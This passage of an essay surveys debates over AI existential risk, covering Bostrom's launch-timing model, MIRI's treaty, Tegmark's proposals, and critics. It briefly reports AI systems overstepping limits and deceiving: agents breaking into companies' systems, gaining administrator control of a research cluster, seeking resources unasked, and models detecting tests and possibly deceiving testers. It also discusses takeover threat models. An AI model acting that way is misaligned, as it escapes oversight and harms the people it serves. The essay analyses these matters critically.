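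If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19%. Waiting another year would lower the risk by about two percentage points, but one person in forty would die before the launch, so the gain and loss would roughly cancel out. If research cuts the risk by only 1% a year, the best time to launch is when the risk is still 69%.

Bostrom doubts that progress will be so steady. At present, safety researchers have to study weaker systems and hope that the lessons carry over. Once a system capable of becoming superintelligent exists, they can test that system and use its help. He expects very rapid progress for some weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and much slower progress after that. In many of his scenarios, the best plan, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to build such a system sooner than people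 otherwise would and then pause for months or a few years before releasing it widely.

Other assumptions change the best launch date. In the basic model, people should wait longer if they care less about the distant future, because the 1,400 years count for less, or if they dislike gambling with their lives. Giving extra weight to the worst-off usually favours an earlier launch, since people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and often less time to wait. Bostrom also argues that developers should keep testing the system rather than fix a date in advance, launching sooner if it passes and working longer if it fails.

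### Who and what the model leaves out

Bostrom's most important modelling choice is to count only people who are alive now. His model includes the years they would lose to extinction, but not the loss of everyone who might have lived later.

Counting future people can reverse the answer. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argued that, for someone who wants to maximise total welfare, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. His two papers are consistent because he adopts a different moral standpoint in each. He has said he would not endorse the standpoint of the 2026 paper all things considered, though it might form part of a more plausible view.

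Critics find it too narrow even for that. People alive today care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. Many want their children to have children, and would be horrified to learn that the world would end the day after they died peacefully. Bostrom considers people's concern for their relatives but thinks it roughly cancels out, because young people who have time to wait also love parents who don't. That may be right about particular relatives, but it doesn't cover the wish for humanity to continue.

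Bostrom's better reply is that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on anyone who might live thousands of years from now, so his standpoint may describe their behaviour more accurately than one that counts all future people equally. But how governments behave is a poor guide to whether they should accept a 69% risk of extinction.

Another weakness of the comparison with surgery is that a patient can refuse an operation, whereas a company that launched a superintelligence would decide for everyone, including those who would rather keep their forty years. Death and a very long life are also not the only possible results. A superintelligence might leave people alive under a permanent tyranny, which could be worse than death.

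Ordinary medicine might also treat ageing. Suppose it doubled the remaining 40 years of life to 80. If the risk started at 50% and fell by 10% a year, the best wait would grow from 9 years to about 15. Bostrom accepts that progress against ageing would justify a longer delay, but he does not estimate how likely such progress is.

Bostrom warns that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He is right to, because his model's results range from launching now to waiting 26 years, depending on numbers that nobody knows. But he is also right that supporters of a long delay should account for the people who would die during it. About 62 million people die each year at the present rate, and a successful superintelligence might have saved many of them.

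### From friendly AI to a shutdown

In 2000 Yudkowsky founded the organisation that became MIRI to speed up the arrival of superintelligence. Within a few years he concluded that a carelessly built superintelligence would be fatal, and the organisation turned to the problem of building a friendly one. For most of the next two decades, he hoped that careful researchers would solve that problem before careless ones built AGI.

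By 2022 Yudkowsky had lost hope. On 1 April he announced, ostensibly as a joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". He opened the announcement by writing that humanity obviously wasn't going to solve alignment "or even try very hard" (quoted in Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*).

A year later Yudkowsky asked governments to step in. Tegmark's institute had just published its letter calling for a six-month pause, and Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought it didn't go far enough, according to Business Insider. He set out his own proposal in a Time essay, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down* (2023). Governments would ban large training runs worldwide and indefinitely, with no exception for themselves or their armed forces. They would track every advanced AI chip and lower the limit on training as algorithms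 improved. If a country outside the agreement built a large data centre for AI, the others should be willing to destroy it from the air. He wanted nuclear powers to accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" if preventing large training runs required it.

Yudkowsky was asking states to make an agreement and to enforce it even against states that hadn't joined, though some readers took this for a call to violence by individuals. The demand is extreme, but it follows from how likely he thinks disaster is. The New York Times profile *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025) begins with the reporter recalling that Yudkowsky put the chance of AI killing him at 99.5%. With that figure, Bostrom's simplest model gives people an average of 7 more years of life after a launch, compared with 40 if nobody ever launches. On those numbers, even someone who cares only about people now alive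 should oppose a launch.

Soares, MIRI's president, has acted on similar beliefs. He thinks humanity probably has less than ten years left and hasn't paid into his retirement account for a decade, according to Gioino (2026) in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*.

### The treaty

The last part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is about what to do. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* says its bluntness is deliberate, because MIRI believes that the public is tired of carefully tested messages and might oppose AI if somebody made the case without hedging.

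The book's website includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which its drafters offer as an illustration. They say they are not experts in international law and that their numbers are best guesses.

The draft relies mainly on controlling hardware, because chips are easier to find than software. Countries would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025) into registered buildings open to inspectors. They would also ban any training run of more than 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. This is less than a tenth of what OpenAI used to train GPT-4. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would take two years to reach the limit, so a group would find it hard to exceed the limit with one small hidden cluster. A stricter limit of 10<sup>23</sup> would apply to further training of existing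 models.

A fixed limit on computing power would not work for long by itself. If better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result by two-thirds every year, a system that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train today would take 10<sup>24</sup> in a little over four years. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training. This may be its most intrusive part, because governments would have to police what scientists study and publish. MIRI cites as a precedent the American "born secret" doctrine, under which information about nuclear weapons is classified from the moment it exists.

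An international agency would inspect suspected sites, and host countries would have to admit its inspectors within 24 hours. A country that kept breaking the treaty's rules would normally face trade restrictions or sanctions first. As a last resort, other countries could sabotage its AI systems or bomb the facilities, whether or not it had signed the treaty. The treaty has no end date, but a country could leave with a year's notice if it first gave up or disabled its large chip clusters.

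MIRI's researchers later produced a version that might be easier to negotiate. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) aims to postpone superintelligence until people know how to make it safe, which might take decades. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the United States and China would sign first. Each would have a veto and would use its own intelligence agencies to check on the other. They could start with smaller steps, such as promising not to attack each other's critical infrastructure with AI and giving notice of large training runs. MIRI answers the objection that governments lack the will for this by arguing that they lack the will for many policies until a crisis or public pressure changes that.

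The technical objection may be harder to answer. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, MIRI researcher Scher (2025) concedes that inspectors would have trouble telling harmless AI work from dangerous work. Inspectors can count missiles and tell what they are for, but the same cluster of chips can run a chatbot and later train its successor.

Yudkowsky and Soares want to delay superintelligence, not prevent it for ever. Bostrom notes their suggestion that genetically enhanced people, much cleverer than anyone alive today, might eventually help to build it safely. Their plan therefore needs a ban that can last at least a generation.

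On 16 September 2026, a year after the book came out, Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien reviewed the year's events in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*. They wrote that AI agents had begun to automate hours of programming at a time, that Anthropic had found its Mythos model could hack as well as a nation state, and that agents had broken into other companies' systems over the summer. They added that the book had won praise from people as different as the actor Whoopi Goldberg and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and that a congressman had held up a copy in Congress.

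The year's incidents support their view that AI companies cannot reliably control the systems they have already built. The incidents give much weaker support to a figure like 99.5%, because investigators found agents that pursued their tasks recklessly but none with a lasting goal of its own. Despite the praise, no government has adopted the treaty.

### Tools instead of a new species

Tegmark's demands have also grown. The Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded in 2014, began by funding safety research, and in 2017 it drew up the Asilomar principles, a list of guidelines for developing AI responsibly. Its open letter of March 2023 asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and called on governments to force them to stop if they refused. According to Business Insider, the early signatories included Elon Musk and Apple co-founder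 Steve Wozniak. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, but no major laboratory paused.

Companies might at least have agreed to a short pause, and one successful pause could have made the next one easier. Yudkowsky thought six months was better than nothing but far too short to solve the problem. Bostrom's model suggests that the pause may also have come too early, because a pause does most good when researchers can use it to study a system that is nearly ready. He warns that people who sit through a pointless early pause may be less willing to accept a useful one later.

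In October 2025 the institute published a statement with no time limit, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in AI, as well as Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. The statement is a single sentence that sets no limit on computing power and doesn't mention inspections or force. This made it easy for people who disagree on most other issues to sign, but it left open the hardest questions, including how to enforce the prohibition.

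The institute's Pro-Human AI Declaration, published in 2026, is broader. It calls for humans to stay in charge of AI, for limits on concentrated power, for companies to be legally responsible for the harm their systems do, and for powerful systems to have off switches. It also repeats the demand to prohibit superintelligence until the same two conditions hold. Extinction has become one concern among several, which gives people who worry about jobs or children a reason to join. But a coalition this broad could achieve some of its other aims and still fail to stop superintelligence.

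Tegmark proposes building powerful tools that stay under human control instead of superintelligence. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, helps medical researchers without running a company or making plans of its own. If tools like this can cure most diseases, the patient in Bostrom's surgery analogy has a safer treatment. It is uncertain whether they can, and the market has moved towards agents, so Tegmark's proposal depends on laws to keep developers from going further in that direction.

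In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro proposed that more powerful AI systems should run only if a computer can check a mathematical proof that they meet stated safety requirements. A proof can guarantee that a program will never do something that engineers have defined exactly. But nobody has an exact definition of harming people, so this approach suits a narrow tool better than an agent with access to the whole world.

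Tegmark's images of the danger also differ from the paperclip story. He compares superintelligence to a new species, and in a 2023 essay for Time he recalled that humans had driven the West African black rhinoceros to extinction. They didn't hate rhinos, but they were cleverer and had other uses for the animals' habitat and horns. The comparison doesn't need premise 5, that the machine pursues its goal without limit, because the humans didn't pursue theirs that way. It does need premise 6, that the machine can overpower humanity, because a species that can't defend itself depends on the goodwill of one that can destroy it.

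In *The Hopium Wars*, a 2024 essay, Tegmark answered a common objection to a ban, that China would build superintelligence if America didn't. He argued that neither country would win a race to build a machine that nobody can control, and that each government could restrict its own companies out of self-interest, as it does when it regulates medicines, without trusting the other. This is probably his best argument for a programme less drastic than Yudkowsky's. But it works only if both governments believe they would lose control. A government that thought it had an even chance of keeping control, and feared what its rival would do with the same machine, might still race.

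### What governments have done

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for an AI slowdown. Linford (2026) reports in *Beijing calls the AI slowdown a Cold War playbook* that Washington rejected the call, though OpenAI and xAI backed it. China's foreign ministry dismissed it as "fearmongering". The essay had also urged the United States to hold China back, which is likely to make negotiations with China harder to open. To Beijing, a slowdown combined with measures against Chinese AI looks like a plan to keep America ahead.

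Later that month, twenty countries and the European Union asked the United Nations for a watchdog with the power to check whether AI developers were following the rules. Linford's *Twenty nations ask the UN to referee the AI frontier* (2026) also reports that the group did not include the United States or China, and that OpenAI promoted an American-led alternative. The request is closer to the inspectors MIRI asks for than any earlier government proposal, but it would work only if the United States and China, the two leading countries in AI, let the inspectors in.

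Also in September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. The magazine Reason objected in the headline of its November report, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*.

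A ban on superintelligence would come too late if it applied only once a superintelligence existed, but if it also covered the development leading up to one, it might prohibit systems that people already use. In November Casar gave priority to a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. This would target the intelligence explosion directly, but legislators would still have to specify how much AI help human researchers may have.

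### Where the three part

The three differ most visibly over how likely a catastrophe is. Yudkowsky gives 99.5%. In 2025 Tegmark put the chance that highly advanced AI would threaten humanity's existence at 90%, and asked AI companies to publish their own estimates. He cited the physicist Arthur Compton, who wanted to know before the first nuclear test how likely it was to ignite the atmosphere. Compton said he had accepted odds of about one in three million. Bostrom's paper works through starting risks from 1% to 99% without settling on a figure.

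The disagreement is only partly about these numbers. Tegmark's 90% is low enough to justify a launch in Bostrom's simplest model, if the only alternative is never to launch. When waiting is possible, the table above gives a delay of 5 to 26 years for the same estimate. How long anyone should wait depends heavily on how quickly research lowers the risk, which is what Bostrom and Yudkowsky disagree about most.

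Bostrom expects the best research to happen once the dangerous system exists. Yudkowsky thinks it is too late to learn by then, because the system might deceive its testers. Today's models often detect when they are being tested, which supports Yudkowsky's worry, but researchers also learn far more from working with real models than they did from imagining them.

Whether to count future generations matters most to people with moderate estimates of the risk. MIRI quotes Geoffrey Hinton as once giving a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity within twenty years, though he later said he thought the risk was over 50%. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* asks what governments should do if the chance were "only" 10%. Under Bostrom's basic model, if they care only about the lifespans of people now alive, they should launch immediately,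 or within two years if research halves the risk every year. If they also count future generations, they should wait for as long as research keeps making the launch much safer. At 99.5%, a launch is a bad bet even for people now alive. Tegmark also raises the question of who decides, so his institute's statement requires public support as well as scientific agreement.

They also disagree about whether a ban can hold. Bostrom lists many ways one could backfire. Research might move into secret military programmes, or to countries with fewer scruples. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during a ban, so that AI advances suddenly when it ends. Strict enforcement might require a control system that makes the world more authoritarian, and a temporary ban could become permanent. He is more comfortable with a pause by the leading company, because it needs no new authority and ends when a competitor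 catches up. But he admits that the leader is probably only a few months ahead, which leaves time for little more than the first burst of safety research he hopes for.

MIRI argues that a ban could hold because few companies can make advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Uranium is much easier to obtain, yet the Non-Proliferation Treaty has probably kept the number of nuclear powers lower than it would otherwise have been. It did not stop India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea from building nuclear weapons. The world has survived those four failures, but if Yudkowsky is right, it would not survive one secret superintelligence. By his reasoning, a ban that failed after twenty years would have helped only if people had learned to build superintelligence safely by then.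 Bostrom would also worry about a ban that became permanent.

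## Is the scenario a good threat model?

A country that limits chips and training runs is guarding against one danger, a machine that gets far ahead of everyone else. That may be the wrong danger to guard against, even if most of the six premises are true. Similarly, burglars do sometimes tunnel into bank vaults, but a bank that thickens its vault floor has spent its money in the wrong place if a clerk is stealing from the accounts.

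A good threat model explains how the harm would happen, so that people know which steps to block. It also predicts something they can observe, leads to useful action, and doesn't make other dangers harder to notice.

### The mechanism

The paperclip scenario does well on the first test because, unlike a vague warning that AI might be dangerous, it describes steps that engineers can try to block. A system acquires a goal that its makers didn't intend, works out that it is more likely to achieve the goal if it gains power and avoids correction, and behaves well until people can no longer stop it. Engineers can try changing the training, limiting the goal, restricting the system's access or looking for signs of deception.

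The popular version wrongly suggests that the danger comes from a careless order. Anyone who used it as a guide would write more careful instructions, which do little about a goal that a model picked up in training. An expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* had a broader worry about Bostrom's and Tegmark's books. The expert said that their "wonderful stories" make the risk easy to talk about, but that the greatest risk may lie elsewhere.

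### Reasoning that nobody could check

In a 2016 talk published on Idle Words, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers". He thought it was fun to think about but impossible to test with the technology of the time. He distrusted people who feel sure of preposterous conclusions they reached through a long chain of abstract reasoning.

He contrasted them with the physicists at Los Alamos who asked in 1945 whether a nuclear test could set the atmosphere on fire. The physicists could work out the answer because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well, whereas nobody understands minds that well. This is true, but it gives both sides less reason to be confident. Without that calculation, the physicists would have had no good reason to think the test was safe.

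Cegłowski's point about experiments was largely right in 2016, but researchers can now test some of the scenario's steps. Omohundro predicted that AI systems would try to get resources nobody had told them to get, and this partly came true in the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody can run a realistic test of the last steps, in which a machine overpowers humanity. The scenario is also hard to refute, because a machine waiting for a chance to take over would behave as well as a safe one. Its defenders could make it easier to test by saying in advance what evidence would lower their estimates of the risk.

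Cegłowski also argued that an AI on a server would have to talk people into helping it, and that even Stephen Hawking couldn't talk a cat into a carrier. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) replied that an internet connection is enough to open an email account, rent computers or hire somebody. In 2026 Claude Mythos 5 looked for a phone number and the money to pay for it, and AI agents gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. Defeating humanity would be far harder, but lacking a body is clearly less of an obstacle than he supposed.

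Cegłowski also pointed out that AI was advancing because people trained fairly simple networks on large amounts of data, and that an AI could improve such networks only by retraining them. Models still improve mainly through retraining, and none has rewritten itself within days. But AI now helps write the code for its successors, and Kaplan credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in capability.

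He also argued that a lone genius can't do much, because intelligence is spread across a whole civilisation. MIRI answered that a server farm would hold many geniuses, each able to pass on what it learned. The agents that attacked Hugging Face shared their discoveries in a similar way.

Cegłowski has done better on motives. He expected complex minds to have complex motivations, and guessed that a paperclip maximiser would spend its time writing poems about paperclips. MIRI replied that a simple goal can direct very complex planning, as in a company that tries to maximise its value. That is possible, but the agents of 2026 were easily swayed and made sacrifices for each other, and other models have failed in inconsistent ways. None of them looked much like a maximiser. MIRI accepted that designers might be able to limit machines' ambitions, but doubted that the pursuit of profit would lead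 companies to do so.

One of his arguments supports the people he was criticising. He asked how programmers who can't build a secure webcam could give a superintelligence a reliable moral code. MIRI agreed and concluded that designers should aim for systems that stay safe when people make mistakes. The Claude break-ins of 2026 began with a mistake of this kind.

### Present harms

Near the end of his talk, Cegłowski returned to the subject of Los Alamos. He compared the technology industry to physicists who worry so much about igniting the atmosphere that they forget they are building nuclear weapons.

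The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and colleagues (2023) made this criticism in more detail when Tegmark's institute called for a pause. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they objected that the institute's letter dealt with none of the harm AI was already doing, such as the exploitation of workers, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They also thought that talk of powerful digital minds shifts responsibility from companies to machines.

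Bender and Alex Hanna, who directs research at Gebru's institute, made a similar case in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They listed wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and discrimination in housing and health care, and accused AI companies of using talk of extinction to misdirect regulators. According to Horgan's *An AI Critic Talks to a Tech School*, they call such talk hype too in a later book, because it implies that AI has extraordinary powers and that the public must trust its makers to save humanity.

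Bender and Hanna compared language models to enormous Magic 8 Balls and denied that they could reason, but models have since solved mathematical problems that had been too hard for experts. The harms that Bender and Hanna listed, such as wrongful arrests caused by face-recognition errors, don't depend on whether models can reason.

They are also partly right about the industry's image. When a company warns that its product could end the world, it also advertises how powerful the product is, and the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic gave such dangers as a reason to build advanced AI themselves. The criticism fits Yudkowsky poorly, since the treaty he proposes would shut down much of these companies' research. Tegmark's institute has since made demands close to Gebru and Bender's in its Pro-Human AI Declaration.

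In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Gebru and Torres trace the pursuit of AGI to ideas rooted in twentieth-century eugenics, and argue that the movement uses the language of safety to evade accountability. "TESCREAL" is their acronym for a group of beliefs including transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to enhance themselves. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether the label is informative. Even if the history is right, it can't settle whether a superintelligence would be dangerous, but it is a reason to ask who gets to define "safety".

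Whether warnings about extinction distract people is a factual question. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, break the claim into parts, including that such warnings increase hype and investment. They think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the worry and the growth in funding for generative AI, which rose almost eightfold from 2022 to 2023. Uuk works for Tegmark's institute, so he is not neutral, but the point is reasonable.

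In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the effect on public opinion. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total, mostly Americans. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, except for a control group, which read none. All participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much impact those outcomes would have. The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed the average ratings.

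| What people rated | Scale | Change when first measured | Change in the final experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |

Only the two changes in the top row and the +0.18 were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Critics would have predicted the fall of 0.42, which narrowly missed significance, but it did not recur in the final and largest experiment. Participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

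*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* reads too much into this result when it says the claim about distraction "simply is not true". The experiments measured what people thought just after reading headlines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that they did not test the effects on research funding or government agendas. The results are therefore evidence against distraction in individuals, but it may still happen in institutions, since passing two difficult laws is harder for a legislature than worrying about two problems at once is for a voter.

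### Corporations as paperclip maximisers

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang thinks the scenario describes a danger that already exists. His *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017) discusses Elon Musk's version, in which an AI that picks strawberries ends up covering the planet with strawberry fields. Chiang thinks this single-minded pursuit of growth is typical of technology companies. Salon's *This visionary sci-fi author sees the destruction of human civilization* (2017) quotes him as writing that Silicon Valley's capitalists had "unconsciously created a devil in their own image".

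A company does resemble the paperclip maximiser in some ways. It can always use more profit, so its goal has no natural stopping point, and it can do great harm without malice. Tobacco companies didn't want their customers to die, but they went on selling cigarettes long after they knew that smoking causes cancer, and they fought the regulators who got in their way.

But a superintelligence might have none of a company's weaknesses. A company depends on employees, who can refuse orders, strike or talk to journalists, and its shareholders need breathable air like everyone else. It can't copy its best engineer a million times, and governments can fine it or break it up.

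According to *Corporations are robots, my friend* (2017), Chiang also suggested that a superintelligent AI ought to see that strawberry fields everywhere are in nobody's interest. His own comparison with corporations is evidence against this, because corporations go on pursuing profit even though they employ many clever people who understand that it isn't everything.

Scott Alexander's reply, *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Slate Star Codex, 2018), compares Chiang to someone who notices that fusion power plants would resemble stars and concludes that nobody will ever build one. Alexander is right that the paperclip maximiser's resemblance to a company doesn't make it any less possible. If anything, the resemblance makes the scenario more plausible, because companies are building the most powerful AI systems and have strong reasons to train them to make money.

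### Losing control without a takeover

A company would become more like Chiang's picture if it no longer needed people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose control of its future in this way even if no machine ever tried to seize power.

They start by observing that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. For more than a century, about 60% of American national income has gone to workers. Workers spend their wages, so companies make what workers want, and states need their taxes and cooperation. If AI did nearly all the work, most of that income would go elsewhere. A government that relied on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens, and the companies could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. Anyone who kept people in charge would lose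 out to competitors who handed control to AI.

At first, people might become richer while their influence shrank. Later they might be unable to afford land, energy or food, because AI-run businesses could use those resources more profitably. An inspector looking for one machine with a bad goal might approve every system in such an economy. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to stop this process, and that nobody has a convincing plan for stopping it.

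This is the most serious criticism of the scenario's shape, because someone could accept all the reasoning about worthless goals and still miss the danger. It also leads to different predictions, so people would watch labour's share of income and the sources of tax revenue as well as the behaviour of individual models. According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), much of the protection would have to come from managing how AI spreads through society and making sure people's needs are met.

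Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the gradual account shows society sliding towards disaster with hardly any resistance. People react to what they expect as well as to what has happened, just as customers can ruin a sound bank by rushing to withdraw their money. Workers who expect to lose their jobs may organise, vote or riot long before AI takes over the economy. Kulveit and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that companies and states would use their growing power to weaken such opposition. They may be right, but this depends on who acts first, and the AI bills now before the US Congress suggest that opposition can start early.

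The paperclip story also leaves out deliberate misuse. Swoboda and colleagues cite researchers who showed that a program designed to find medicines could easily generate thousands of possible chemical weapons instead. The program had no goal of its own that could go wrong. A perfectly obedient AI would be more useful to a poisoner than an unreliable one, unless its makers had taught it to refuse. Preventing misuse therefore requires controlling who can use a system, rather than controlling the system itself as the paperclip scenario requires.

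### Neighbours who like paperclips

The scenario may also encourage people to see any mind with different values as an enemy, a worry Carlsmith took up in the essay that followed *An Even Deeper Atheism*. Yudkowsky made the machine's goal meaningless partly so that nobody would sympathise with it. Carlsmith thinks this makes it easy to forget that others' wishes can matter even when their values differ from ours.

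He imagines people who are kind and law-abiding but spend all their spare money on paperclips, which they keep in their own gardens and warehouses. In a liberal society their neighbours would leave them alone, as they would a stamp collector. A paperclip maximiser is frightening because it would kill the neighbours and take their property, and a machine with a nobler goal, such as maximising pleasure, might do the same.

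Carlsmith separates two fears that the story combines. One is that AI will kill people, steal from them or overthrow their governments. The other is that AI will fill the future with things that humans consider worthless. Most societies have firm rules against murder and theft, but a liberal society has no general rule against pursuits that others consider worthless. He stresses that he isn't predicting misaligned AIs will be good neighbours, and he accepts that people may defend themselves against ones that aren't.

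The distinction is useful in practice because inspectors can check whether a system breaks into computers or takes money, but can't easily check whether it shares human values. The comparison with hobbyists weakens over time, however, because AI systems could copy themselves in minutes and earn far more than people do. In a society that respected everyone's property, they might legally turn most of the resources into paperclips.

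### Whether it helps people to act

Campaigners have had mixed results with warnings of extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, found that such warnings have not led to sustained public action, perhaps because people avoid thinking about death and can't connect the danger to their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern rose more when the messages were about jobs, relationships and mental health than when they were about extinction. These findings are about persuasion, so they don't show which danger is greater.

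Many people who work on AI don't know the argument well either. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with experience of machine learning, about two-thirds of them academics. Only 21% knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (The abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.) Even so, 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

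People who knew the term were less likely to think the risks are overstated, and Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. The evidence for this is thin. The correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. People who already worry about AI are also more likely to learn the vocabulary, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. Only about 10% of the people Field emailed replied. When he gave participants a short passage about AI risk, their views hardly changed.

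The scenario has been most useful to researchers, who have used it to design tests for resistance to shutdown and methods for limiting what a machine does. In 2017 MIRI recommended building systems for limited tasks instead of open-ended goals. Gebru and Torres, who reject most of MIRI's outlook, also want engineers to work on defined tasks for which they can develop safety procedures. If companies followed this advice, a paperclip maximiser would be much less likely. But thousands of limited, obedient systems could still do most of the world's work, so the advice would do little to prevent the gradual loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe.
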